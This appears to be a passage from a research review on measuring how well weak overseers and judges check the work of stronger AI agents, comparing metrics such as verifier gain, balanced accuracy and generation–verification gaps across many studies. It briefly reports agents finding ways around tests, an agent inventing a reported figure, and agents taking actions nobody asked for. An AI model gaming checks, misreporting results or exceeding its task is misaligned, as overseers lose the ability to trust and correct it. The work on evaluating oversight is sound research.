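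These experiments give good evidence that checks for coding agents fail in many ways and need regular repair. They don't show that checking is harder than doing, because they mostly compare one check with another and never measure the two difficulties on a common scale. The claim also conflicts less with Wei's view than it first seems to, because Wei is describing how easy a check is to run once someone has prepared it, and most of the trouble the Qwen team reports comes from preparing it. Running the tests on the billing program takes seconds, but somebody first has to think of leap years, write tests that accept every correct fix, and keep the agent from finding the answer elsewhere. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the experimenter does this work and may have to repeat some of it whenever agents find a new way around the tests.

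## How can the difficulty of checking be measured against the difficulty of doing?

We need a common scale to compare the difficulty of checking with the difficulty of doing, and raw scores don't provide one. A model that repairs 20% of a set of faulty programs has skill, since random edits would repair almost none. But a judge that gives the right verdict on 60% of attempted repairs may have no skill, because if 60% of the repairs are good, it can get that score by accepting everything.

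Most researchers measure the difficulty of checking indirectly, by how useful a judge is. They let a model attempt a task several times, use the judge's verdicts to choose among the attempts, and measure how much the success rate rises. Doing and checking are then both measured by success rates on the same task. Nearly all of these studies use questions with short answers, such as mathematics problems, because researchers can check the judge's verdicts against known answers.

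### Choosing the better of two answers

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) makes an early version of this comparison. It measures three abilities of one model in terms of answer quality: writing answers, telling good answers from poor ones, and explaining what is wrong with an answer. G is the average quality of a single answer. D is the average quality of whichever of two answers the model rates higher. For C, the model criticises both answers, a human decides which criticisms are valid and how severe they are, and the answer with the milder flaw is chosen. C is the average quality of the answers chosen this way.

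D − G shows how well the model recognises its own poor answers. It was positive except on tasks the models couldn't do at all. D − C shows how much the model recognises but fails to explain. It was positive for summaries of text passages and for a type of logic puzzle, and negative for addition and reading-comprehension questions. For summaries, D − C stayed about the same as the models got larger.

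Counting correct verdicts would have been simpler, but the count depends on how many of the answers are good, which changes from model to model. It also mixes the skill of judging answers with the skill of noticing which questions are hard, and a judge that sees answers to many different questions can score well using only the second. To choose between two answers to the same question, the judge has to look at the answers.

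The study's weak point was its ground truth for summaries, which came from human labellers. In a separate test, some labellers wrote summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. Other labellers found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. The summary scores therefore reflect the judgement of people who can miss flaws.

### How much do a judge's scores improve the answers?

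Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the idea into a general formula and named it the generation–verification gap. Let f be the model that writes the answers, g the judge, and J(f) the share of f's answers that are correct. The judge scores each answer, and each answer then receives a weight that depends on its score. If f[g] stands for the reweighted answers,

gap(f, g) = J(f[g]) − J(f).

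With yes-or-no verdicts, reweighting means discarding the rejected answers. Suppose a model answers a problem ten times and gets four right. The judge keeps five answers, three of them right. The success rate rises from 40% to 60%, so the gap is 20 points. A relative version divides the gap by the room for improvement, which is 60 points here, and gives one third. The relative version is useful for strong models, because a model that is right 99% of the time can't have a gap of more than one point, however good the judge is.

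In most experiments, models judged their own answers. Each model answered every question 128 times and gave one verdict per answer. On two sets of mathematics problems, the smallest models had gaps of about zero or below. The relative gap rose steadily with the computing power used to pretrain the model, provided that the model reasoned before giving a score out of ten. The absolute gap showed no such trend. The models also tended to give their own answers high scores, most often a ten.

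Song and colleagues' results on four-by-four Sudoku puzzles show that a task's structure is a poor guide to how hard it is for a particular model to check. The largest Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and using its own verdicts raised that by 17.0 points, roughly tripling its success rate. The three smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing, even though a finished grid is easy to check. This may be because the models' training data included many examples of people checking mathematics but few of people checking Sudoku.

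A model can also check work that it can't do. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes an experiment with routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Such routes are generally hard to find but easy to check. Models trained to recognise valid routes did so accurately but couldn't produce any. So experimenters can't assume that a weak overseer that fails at a task will also fail to check it.

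The most relevant result for weak-to-strong experiments comes from varying the judge and the answering model separately. The gap grew as the judge became more capable and shrank as the answering model became more capable, because its errors were harder to detect. When a smaller model judged a larger one, the gap was sometimes zero or negative, meaning that using the smaller model's verdicts to filter the larger model's answers did not improve them.

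### Recognising a fact and recalling it

The gap almost vanished on factual questions. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41.5% of them correctly, and its verdicts improved this by at most 0.28 points. Song and colleagues had expected this because they reasoned that a model either has learned a fact or hasn't, so checking adds little.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight models on sentences that stated them. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it, but the gap between recognition and recall usually closed with more training. Later training on unrelated facts damaged recall much more than recognition.

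The two results don't necessarily conflict. Davidson and colleagues gave the models candidate answers that included the right one, whereas Song's models judged only their own answers. A model that would recognise the made-up cure but never thinks of it does well when shown the answer, but gains nothing from filtering its own guesses. Song's models may also have seen some facts so often, and others so rarely, that there were few they could recognise more reliably than they could recall.

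How hard checking appears also depends on which wrong answers the experimenter uses. Davidson and colleagues point out that a model checking a claim about the capital of France can reject "Banana" far more easily than "London". In one experiment, they replaced the answer to an invented fact and continued training. The models then produced only the new answer, but accepted both the new and old answers when checking. The same model could therefore look like a poor judge when tested on the old answer and a good one when tested on a different wrong answer. For an agent testbed, the safest choice is to use failures that the strong agent actually produces.

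Davidson and colleagues distinguish at least three settings in which people speak of a generation–verification gap. These are facts, computation (as in Sudoku), and taste (as when a reader recognises great prose without being able to write it). An agent's work can involve all three, so a gap measured on trivia questions is weak evidence of the gap in that work.

### When a large gap means poor checking

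In Song's sense, a large gap is good news about the judge. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, use the same name for almost the opposite. They had a model answer each question 100 times and used various methods to choose one of the answers. Their own method, Weaver, combines the scores of many imperfect judges and gives more weight to those it estimates to be accurate. They define the gap as

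gap = Pass@K − success rate of the chosen answers,

where Pass@K is the share of questions for which at least one of K answers is correct. A perfect judge would always find a correct answer if there was one, so its gap would be zero.

The table shows their average results on four sets of questions. The last two columns follow from the accuracies.

| How the answer is chosen | Accuracy (%) | Improvement over one attempt | Shortfall from a perfect judge |
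|---|---|---|---|
| The model checks its own answers | 66.9 | −1.5 | 25.0 |
| First answer | 68.4 | 0 | 23.5 |
| Simple average of ten reward models | 69.1 | 0.7 | 22.8 |
| Most common answer | 72.2 | 3.8 | 19.7 |
| Weaver | 87.7 | 19.3 | 4.2 |
| Perfect judge (Pass@100) | 91.9 | 23.5 | 0 |

The last two columns always add up to 23.5. With a fixed set of answers, a better judge therefore increases the gap in Song's sense and reduces it in Weaver's sense by the same amount. (Song's formula averages over all the answers that the judge keeps rather than picking one, but it points in the same direction as the third column.)

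Papers use "generation–verification gap" to mean different things, which can easily mislead a reader who compares them. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a model to agree with its own most common answer. They expected this to work as long as majority voting gives a "positive" gap, meaning an improvement like the 3.8 points in the table. For the same voting method, Saad-Falcon and colleagues would report a gap of 19.7 points and treat it as a shortfall to be fixed. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* uses the phrase to mean that a task's correct answers are harder to generate than to verify, without reference to any judge. Anyone who reports a gap should therefore state what was subtracted from what.

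The shortfall from Pass@K also has a drawback, because it depends on K. More attempts can only raise Pass@K, so the gap can widen while the judge stays the same. Some of the added successes will be luck, since three of the four question sets are multiple-choice and a model that guesses a hundred times will often pick the right option at least once. For agents, a hundred attempts at every task would also be expensive.

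### Verifier gain

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, propose a measure that needs only one round of verdicts:

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy.

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and solver accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. The gain is precision minus solver accuracy, and it estimates how much the success rate would rise if the model kept trying until the judge accepted an answer. Lu and colleagues tested this estimate by pairing 12 models with one another, using each as both solver and judge, and allowing up to ten attempts per problem. The gain predicted the actual improvement, and did so better with ten attempts than with three.

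As before, let p be the share of attempts that succeed, a the share of successes that the judge accepts, and b the share of failures that it accepts. A little algebra gives

gain = p(1 − p)(a − b) / (a·p + b·(1 − p)).

The denominator is the share of attempts the judge accepts. The gain is positive whenever a is greater than b, but it also depends on p and approaches zero when nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail.

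The full study covered 37 models and nine benchmarks. Models that were better at solving problems also judged answers more accurately, but they were no better at improving their own answers, because they more often accepted their own mistakes. Answers improved most when the judge came from a different model family. The more a judge's own solutions resembled those it was judging, the more wrong answers it accepted. An experimenter who compares a small overseer from the agent's own family with a large one from another family is therefore changing both size and family.

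A small gain from checking doesn't always mean that checking is hard, because a model that already checks its work while solving a problem has less to gain from checking it again. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of the solutions from the Qwen3 models and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, compared with 1 to 2% for two older families.

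The gains also varied by task. They were higher for mathematics problems, Sudoku and logic puzzles, and lower for matrix multiplication and for questions that depend on factual knowledge, where checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as finding it. Lu and colleagues explain the matrix result by saying that checking a product offers no shortcut. There is a quick random test, which multiplies both sides by a random vector and compares the results, but a fast check helps only if the overseer has learned it and applies it.

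### One weak overseer, measured several ways

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. A strong agent makes 200 attempts to repair faulty programs, and hidden tests show that 120 succeeded. A weak overseer reads the trajectories without seeing the tests. It accepts 108 of the 120 successes (a = 90%) and 56 of the 80 failures (b = 70%).

Its accuracy is (108 + 24)/200 = 66%. Its balanced accuracy is the average of 90% and 30%, or 60%. Of the 164 attempts it accepted, 108 were successes, so its precision is 65.9% and its verifier gain is 5.9 points.

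Suppose the overseer can repair only 20% of the programs itself. Comparing that with its 66% score as a judge would exaggerate how much easier checking is than doing, because a judge that accepted every attempt unread would score 60%. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of a judge that always gives the more common verdict, which leaves 6 points here. If 90% of the attempts had succeeded, a judge would have to score above 90% to show any skill.

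A simple model of the overseer makes the comparison with its own repairs fairer. Suppose that it judges perfectly on the 20% of tasks that it can do itself. On the other 80%, it accepts seven attempts out of eight, regardless of their quality. If the agent succeeds equally often on both groups of tasks, the overseer accepts

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 90% of successes and 0.8 × 0.875 = 70% of failures.

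These are the rates in the example, so the overseer's verdicts are no better than expected from a judge that can check only work it could have done itself. In this model, a − b equals the overseer's own success rate, so an experimenter can compare the two directly. Here both are 20%, which gives no sign that checking is easier than doing. The comparison is rough, since an overseer that can do a task may still misjudge someone else's way of doing it.

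If the overseer is allowed to run the hidden tests, it accepts 114 successes and 4 failures. This makes a − b 90%, so checking is clearly much easier than doing. The three other judges in the table show where particular measures fail.

| Judge | Successes accepted (of 120) | Failures accepted (of 80) | Accuracy (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | Verifier gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 120 | 80 | 60 | 50 | 0 |
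| Weak overseer | 108 | 56 | 66 | 60 | 5.9 |
| Overseer with hidden tests | 114 | 4 | 95 | 95 | 36.6 |
| Accepts only the most obvious successes | 12 | 0 | 46 | 55 | 40 |
| Accepts every attempt at an easy task | 90 | 10 | 80 | 81.3 | 30 |

The judge that accepts only the most obvious successes has the highest possible gain, even though it rejects nine out of ten successes. It takes Christiano's policy of sending back unclear work to an extreme. This may be fine for a customer who can wait for a clear success, but the gain is then a poor measure of how well the judge understands the work in general.

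The judge in the last row accepts every attempt at an easy task and rejects every attempt at a hard one, without looking at the work. Half of the attempts were at easy tasks, where the agent succeeded 90% of the time, and half at hard tasks, where it succeeded 30% of the time. The judge scores well on all three measures, but it can't tell a success from a failure on any single task. An agent that learns by comparing its attempts at the same task would learn nothing from these verdicts, because they would all be the same. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* avoided this problem by always comparing answers to the same question. An experimenter with several attempts per task can do the same, or can calculate the measures separately for each task and average them.

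With 200 attempts, the results are also fairly uncertain. The standard error of the weak overseer's balanced accuracy is

½ × √(0.9 × 0.1/120 + 0.3 × 0.7/80) ≈ 0.029,

or about 3 points. The overseer is very probably better than chance, but the experiment could not reliably distinguish it from one with a balanced accuracy of 63%. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the 200 attempts cover only 20 tasks, the real uncertainty is probably larger, because a judge that misunderstands a task may misjudge every attempt at it.

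### Which mistakes do judges make?

A judge can reject good work or accept bad work, and these errors have different causes. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to 4,444 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. They measured a question's difficulty by how often the models answered it correctly.

Difficulty mainly affected *a*, the share of correct answers that the judges accepted, which rose as questions became easier. The share of wrong answers that they caught showed no consistent trend. Judges often worked out their own answer and compared it with the one they were judging. On hard questions, their own answer was more often wrong, so they rejected correct ones. When judges wrongly rejected correct answers to hard problems, their reasoning contained a mistake in solving the problem in 39.1% of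 cases.

The strength of the model that wrote the answers mainly affected b. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from a small Llama model but 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tend to contradict themselves or make obvious mistakes, whereas a strong model's argument often follows consistently from an early mistake and so looks sound.

A weak overseer will probably look much better when tested on a weak agent's failures than on failures by the strong agent it is meant to supervise. Experimenters therefore have to use the strong agent's own attempts, and they should repeat the measurement if the agent changes, because it can quickly go out of date. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers that the models themselves had approved, the generation–verification gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds.

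A more capable judge helped most on questions of medium difficulty, where balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the judge's own ability to answer them. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%. On hard verbal reasoning, it was below 50%, which is worse than guessing. When judging answers from strong models, GPT-4o was barely more useful than a model with 7 billion parameters. Judges of quite different strength can therefore look alike if a testbed contains only very easy or very hard tasks. The models Zhou and colleagues used are well behind today's, and the general pattern is more likely to hold for current models than the exact percentages are.

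### Is judging an answer as hard as finding it?

Two studies seem to answer this question differently. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) compared judges with and without the correct answer. They scored the judges using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the true verdicts and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The weak overseer in the invented example would score about 0.17. On hard mathematics problems, the large model DeepSeek v3 scored 0.72 without the correct answer and 0.98 with it. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the correct answer.

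Judges without the answer also did worse on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two sets of difficult exam questions, and in more than 80% of their mistakes, the frontier judges accepted a wrong answer. These results suggest that, for such questions, most of the difficulty of judging is in working out the right answer. That fits with what Zhou and colleagues saw judges do, and with Lu's low gains on factual questions. But the results don't show that judging is as hard as solving, because Chandak and colleagues compared one way of judging with another, rather than judging with solving, and 0.72 is still far better than chance.

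Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, directly compared checking with solving and concluded that checking tends to be easier. They collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent problems from mathematics competitions. Human experts graded all 1,860 steps, which took more than 500 hours. Each model then graded the steps of its own solutions. On almost every problem, the share of steps that a model graded correctly was higher than the share it had got right.

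This comparison has the same flaw as comparing 66% with 20% in the invented example. A model that accepts every step grades only the right steps correctly, so its grading accuracy equals the share of steps that are right. If only 30% of the steps are right, a coin toss would grade about 50% of them correctly, and rejecting every step would grade 70% correctly. A model can therefore score higher at checking than at solving without understanding any of the mathematics.

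The balanced accuracies in the same study are better evidence. GPT-5 reached 86.5% on individual steps and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 70.6%, so these models could tell many right steps from wrong ones. GPT-4.1 reached only 56.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 54.3%. The weaker judges accepted nearly every step, including the wrong ones. On problems this difficult, the weaker judges' results give little support to Pandit and colleagues' hope that judges may not need to be as capable as the models they check.

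The comparison between doing and checking also depends on the unit of work. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were right throughout. Solving therefore looks much harder if we count complete solutions than if we count steps. The same is true of an agent's trajectory, where most steps may be sensible even when the final result is wrong. An experimenter should use the same unit for both, for instance by comparing the share of tasks that the overseer can complete with how well it recognises completed tasks.

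### Which measures suit a testbed?

A testbed is meant to show whether weak verdicts can supervise a strong agent, so the first thing to measure is how well the overseer distinguishes the agent's successes from its failures. Balanced accuracy is the best single number for this. An overseer that accepts everything scores only 50%, the same as guessing, and the score doesn't rise just because the agent succeeds more often. If the agent in the invented example improved until 95% of its attempts succeeded, and the overseer accepted successes and failures at the same rates as before, the verifier gain would fall from 5.9 points to 1.1, while balanced accuracy would stay at 60%.

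Balanced accuracy alone doesn't show which kind of mistake the overseer tends to make. An overseer that accepts 90% of successes and 70% of failures has the same balanced accuracy as one that accepts 30% of successes and 10% of failures, although the first accepts too many failures and the second rejects too many successes. Experimenters should therefore report both acceptance rates and the agent's success rate, so that readers can calculate accuracy, precision and gain.

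Verifier gain is more practical because it measures how much filtering the agent's current attempts by the verdicts would improve the results. Song's relative gap helps compare agents with different success rates. The shortfall from Pass@K shows how much a better judge could still improve the results. None of these numbers predicts how an agent will behave after training on the verdicts, so an experiment that trains on them also needs PGR or another measure of the trained agent.

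To test whether checking is easier than doing, the experimenter also has to measure how often the overseer can complete the tasks itself. The overseer should attempt them in the same form as the agent did. Multiple-choice questions, for example, make doing look easier than it is, because picking an option is partly checking. On a filtered set of GPQA-Diamond questions, Chandak and colleagues found that models scored over 20% lower when they had to write their own answers.

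### Time and cost

None of these measures accounts for the overseer's effort. With unlimited time, a capable overseer could repair every program from scratch and compare its version with the agent's. Its balanced accuracy would be high, but checking would have taken at least as much effort as doing the task.

How well a model checks can depend considerably on how much effort it puts in. Pandit and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120B at its lowest and highest reasoning settings, and its score, which combines accuracy on right and wrong steps, rose from 61.5 to 74.6. They also took a majority vote over up to 16 quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B, but this hardly helped. They suggest that checking a proof requires going through the steps in order, so one careful reading works better than many hasty ones.

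Weaver's good results also took a lot of computation. The full method runs more than 30 judges on the answers, while majority voting, which picks the most common answer, needs none. Majority voting stopped improving at about 4 to 8 exaFLOPs of computation per question (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations), whereas Weaver kept improving up to 512. Saad-Falcon and colleagues then trained a small model to imitate Weaver's scores. The small model kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and used 99.97% less computation for checking.

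In a weak-to-strong experiment, the experimenter should fix the overseer's budget of reasoning, tool calls and time in advance, and give it the same budget when measuring how often it can do the tasks itself. Where possible, measuring balanced accuracy at several budgets is better still. If the weak overseer scores 60% after five minutes per trajectory and 85% after an hour, but the agent needed only ten minutes to do the task, the higher score doesn't show that checking was easier than doing.

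## How well can models judge what an agent has done?

The judges in most of the studies above saw short answers. A trajectory is much longer, often with dozens of screenshots and commands, and the agent may have changed files or settings that don't appear in any of them. There is usually more than one right way to do the task, so the judge can't simply compare the result with a stored answer.

Most research on judging trajectories concerns computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The researchers usually want better training rewards or benchmark scores, so they pick the best judge they can get, and nearly all of their judges are at least as strong as the agent. Two papers from October 2026, both named *VeriCUA*, also tested weaker judges.

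### What does a judge have to do?

A judge first has to find the decisive evidence, which may be far from the end of the trajectory. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that recommended a park in a well-written answer. Two of three judges accepted the answer, but a map 18 steps before the end showed a closer park.

The judge then has to compare the evidence with every part of the instruction. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a web agent looking for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set the right filters and sorted the cars by price, and a human annotator was inclined to accept its choice, even though a cheaper car was visible in the results.

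Finally, the judge has to notice effects nobody asked for. One agent in the same study was asked to compare shipping costs for a car part, but also put the part in the shopping cart. An agent in Sun's study was asked to record one video but recorded three. A checklist based on the instruction can easily miss such effects, because no instruction lists everything an agent should leave alone. Rosset and colleagues therefore have their judge go through the trajectory once more just to look for them.

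### Judging the outcome and judging the process

Suppose an agent finds the right product, but the shop requires a password the agent doesn't have. The user's goal hasn't been met, so the outcome is a failure. But the agent did everything it reasonably could, so Rosset and colleagues would give it full marks for the process.

Their judge, the Universal Verifier, gives both verdicts. It uses GPT-5.2 and works only from a recording of the attempt. It first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, so that the agent's behaviour can't influence them. It then rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and analyses the most relevant ones. It also scores the attempt both with and without the screenshots, which helps it catch claims that the agent made up. In one case, an agent reported that a model had improved a captioning score by 6.2%, although the page the agent had read gave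 2.8%.

Rosset and colleagues compared the judge with people on 246 attempts by Fara-7B, a small web agent. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which has the same scale as Scott's π.

| Agreement (Cohen's κ) | Outcome | Process |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and in-house experts, 140 attempts | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Judge and outside annotators, 106 attempts | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Outside annotators with each other | 0.53–0.57 | 0.36–0.45 |

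Agreement was lower on process than on outcome, and the outside annotators also agreed less with each other about process. The difference was small among the in-house experts, and it reversed on balanced accuracy (about 84% for outcome and 86% for process). Still, people agree more easily on whether a user got what they wanted than on whether an agent's steps were reasonable, so outcomes are the safer ground truth for an experiment.

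The judge was very cautious. It accepted only 1% of the failures in the in-house set and 8% in the other, but it also rejected almost a third of the successes in each. The study paired a strong judge with a weak agent. Rosset and colleagues didn't measure how often GPT-5.2 could do the tasks itself, so we can't tell from the study whether checking the work was easier than doing it.

It does show that people make mistakes when judging. After giving their verdicts, the outside annotators read the judge's reasons and could change their minds. They changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, and 31 of the 34 changes were from success to failure. Many of these were probably real corrections, as with the Porsche, but some may not have been, since participants in Bowman and colleagues' trial accepted false claims that a model had made sound plausible.

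Rosset and colleagues also looked at AgentRewardBench, a 2025 collection of 1,302 web-agent trajectories that Lù and colleagues published with verdicts from human experts. They report that no language model tested on it as a judge had a precision above 70%. They re-examined 30 attempts that the experts had labelled as successes, and considered 8 of them failures. In one, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but chose one showing a phone screenshot. A single reviewer made these corrections under Rosset's own guidelines, so the share of wrong labels is uncertain. Still, an experimenter who uses human verdicts as ground truth should have someone check a sample of them, especially the successes.

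### What a recording leaves out

A judge with only a recording can see only what the agent displayed. If it can inspect the live environment, it can open the saved file, look up a setting or query the application's database.

In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared a language model that judges recordings of an agent's work with programs that check the application's exact state after the agent stops. They built 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, and human annotators judged the agents' attempts at a sample of 120. The language model, which could ask for more screenshots, agreed with the humans on 95 of these tasks, and the programs agreed with them on 113.

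Many of the mistakes the language model missed were tiny on the screen. An agent might type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, or format the wrong selection. In terminal-based applications, the important output may have scrolled out of view.

The hard-coded checks were less accurate at first, however. On the same 120 tasks, their agreement with humans was 85.2% before a round of repairs and 94.1% after it, compared with 79% for the language model. To find faults, Wei and colleagues had an agent attempt 450 simple tasks and compared the checks' verdicts with those of a language model. They traced 76 disagreements to faulty checks and repaired 68 of them. Access to the exact state therefore gave the checks a modest advantage at first, and more than half of their final lead came from debugging.

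Some properties are easier to judge by sight than from a file's contents. For example, a program may not be able to tell whether an arrow in a diagram appears to connect the right two boxes. Wei and colleagues left 17 tasks with such requirements out of the benchmark, which biases the comparison in favour of hard-coded checks.

Both methods in this comparison are ways of checking. The study didn't vary the strength of the language model or compare the model's verdicts with its ability to do the tasks, so it provides evidence about access but little about weak overseers.

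### Does the same model check better than it does?

Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, measured how well Claude Sonnet 4.5 both does and checks the same tasks. Their verifier, VAGEN, starts with the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. If these aren't enough to judge the result, it looks at earlier screenshots. If those aren't enough either, it runs commands or operates the software itself. For example, it can check whether an agent bought a book by opening the shop's order page, which takes much less work than finding and ordering the book.

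On OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks, Claude completed 55.9% of 361 tasks and, as a verifier, judged 83.1% of the attempts correctly. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, it completed 62.1% and judged 93.1% of the attempts correctly. Checking also took fewer steps than doing the task, averaging 17.4 versus 28.5 on the desktop.

Cui and colleagues conclude that the tasks are easy to verify and hard to solve, but raw accuracy exaggerates the difference. The figure to compare with Claude's 55.9% success rate is again *a* − *b*, the share of successes the judge accepts minus the share of failures it accepts. If the judge could check only the tasks it can do, the two figures would be about the same. The published precision and recall imply that VAGEN accepted 94% of successes and 31% of failures, a difference of 63 points, which is only slightly more than 55.9.

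Much of the apparent error came from the benchmark's test scripts, which sometimes rejected good work. One script failed an agent that had changed the browser's language to Korean, as the task required, because it used a command instead of the menus. Another didn't accept "Mount Huashan.jpg" as a name for a photograph of that mountain. Two annotators reviewed every attempt that the scripts had failed and agreed that 34 were successes. These corrections raise Claude's success rate as an agent to about 65%. Against the corrected results, VAGEN accepted 95% of successes and about 11% of failures, a difference of 84 points. On this evidence, checking was clearly easier than doing for a judge as strong as the agent and with access to the live environment.

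Sun and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Gemini 3 Flash as both agent and judge, varying what the judge could see. In the simplest setup, it saw only the instruction and the last screenshot. In another, it wrote one script to inspect the machine. In their own method, the judge first explores the application, then lists the requirements and checks each one on the screen or in stored files and databases. It may decline to give a verdict, which the table counts as a rejection. Some of the table's figures are derived from the published error rates.

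| Balanced accuracy (%) | AndroidWorld | OSWorld | ScienceBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last screenshot only | 77.5 | 73.6 | 67.6 |
| One script with full access | 82.7 | 76.1 | 75.4 |
| Step-by-step inspection | 90.3 | 78.7 | 77.3 |

On OSWorld, the agent succeeded in 44.3% of its attempts. The judge with the last screenshot had an *a* − *b* of 47 points, so it did hardly better than a judge that could check only the tasks it could do itself. The step-by-step method had an *a* − *b* of 57 points. On ScienceBoard, which uses scientific software, both methods exceeded the agent's success rate by more. The agent succeeded in 23.7% of its attempts, while *a* − *b* was 35 points for the last screenshot and 55 for the step-by-step method.

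On ScienceBoard, the judge given the last screenshot had a plain accuracy of 71.6%, lower than the 76.3% it would have scored by rejecting every attempt.

Here too, some of the ground truth was wrong. On OSWorld, the step-by-step method accepted 28 attempts that the benchmark had marked as failures. Sun and colleagues estimate that 18 of those attempts had in fact succeeded, so the method was probably more accurate than the table shows.

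### When agents check their own work

VAGEN judged finished attempts and had instructions to look for evidence. Agents also check their own work before they finish, and *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies how well they do it. Ten agents attempted the programming and system tasks in TerminalBench 2.1, with full access to the environment. Language models read each trajectory to find the point where the agent first had a complete solution, and recorded what the agent concluded from its later checks. Luo and colleagues then replayed the commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the official tests.

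The agents nearly always checked their solutions, but found an error in only 61.4% of the wrong ones. They accepted 90.3% of the correct ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 76%. The solutions in which they reported an error were wrong 92.7% of the time, but the ones they accepted were right only 51.5% of the time.

Together with the other rates, this last figure implies that only about three in ten first solutions were correct, so passing the check raised the chance that a solution was correct by about 20 percentage points. This is still weak evidence, and an overseer who sees in a trajectory that the agent tested its work and found no problem should not be very reassured.

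Agents differed much more in repairing errors than in finding them. They detected between 49% and 72% of wrong solutions and repaired between 24% and 76% of the errors they detected. Repair success correlated closely with how many tasks an agent eventually completed (*r* = 0.98). This suggests that these models vary less in their ability to check work than in their ability to do it, although ten agents are a small sample.

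Models may miss their own errors partly because they repeat the same mistake while checking. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied this in *VeriHarness*, using office work such as reports and spreadsheets. A model attempted each task ten times, then had to choose its best attempt without a reference answer or the grading criteria.

When all ten of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts on one benchmark agreed on a value, that value was wrong 34% of the time. When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common value was right only 47% of the time. A majority vote would therefore keep many errors, and comparing attempts can't reveal an error they all share.

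Zhang and colleagues use two separate checkers. One resolves disagreements between attempts by looking at the source files, for instance by finding that one revenue figure comes from a draft and another from the final report. The other challenges what all the attempts agree on, and might discover that every attempt gave the revenue in dollars when the report used euros. Both can consult a human-written library of common mistakes.

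The table shows average scores over five benchmarks. The improvement over a single attempt is the counterpart of Song's generation–verification gap.

| Average score | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Best judge that only reads the attempts | 49.5 | 51.3 |
| Judge with access to the files | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| Perfect choice among the ten | 62.7 | 63.1 |

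Access to the files hardly helped by itself, since the best judge that only read the attempts did about as well. The two checkers and the library of common mistakes roughly doubled the improvement, but it was still less than a third of what a perfect judge would have achieved.

Most of the improvement came from tasks on which the attempts disagreed. Opus gained 6.1 points on the benchmark where the ten attempts gave different answers, but only 0.6 where all ten gave the same one. The checker that challenged agreement never rejected a value that every attempt had right. It did miss some shared errors, and in about 70% of those cases it had checked an earlier result that was correct, while the mistake was in a later step.

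### What happens when the judge is weaker?

The second *VeriCUA* paper (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a weak overseer. It used judges with 1 to 4 billion parameters to evaluate five agents, most of them much larger. The judge reads the agent's actions and most recent screenshots, and writes a list of conditions for success. If it can't decide whether they hold, it sends the open questions to a separate model, the probe, which operates the software and reports back. The judge can use the probe up to twice.

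Wang and colleagues tested ordinary models as judges, and also trained the small ones on the true outcomes of OSWorld tasks. They did not train the judges on the other two benchmarks, which cover phones and websites.

| Correct verdicts (%) | OSWorld | MobileWorld | WebArena-Verified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.9 | 64.0 | 58.5 | 68.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 75.9 | 74.0 | 59.0 | 69.6 |
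| 4-billion model | 73.7 | 73.5 | 61.5 | 69.6 |
| 1-billion model | 52.3 | 58.8 | 40.5 | 50.5 |
| 4-billion model, trained | 82.0 | 77.5 | 62.8 | 74.1 |
| 1-billion model, trained | 77.1 | 75.5 | 62.3 | 71.6 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a judge's strategy matters more than its size, because the untrained judges, from the 4-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.4, all average 68 to 70%. Their explanation is that the task alone doesn't show which checks will be useful. In one case, the agent had to turn off a presentation setting. An untrained judge had the probe check whether the setting was off, and the probe searched for nine steps without finding it. The trained judge also named the menu, and the probe needed two steps.

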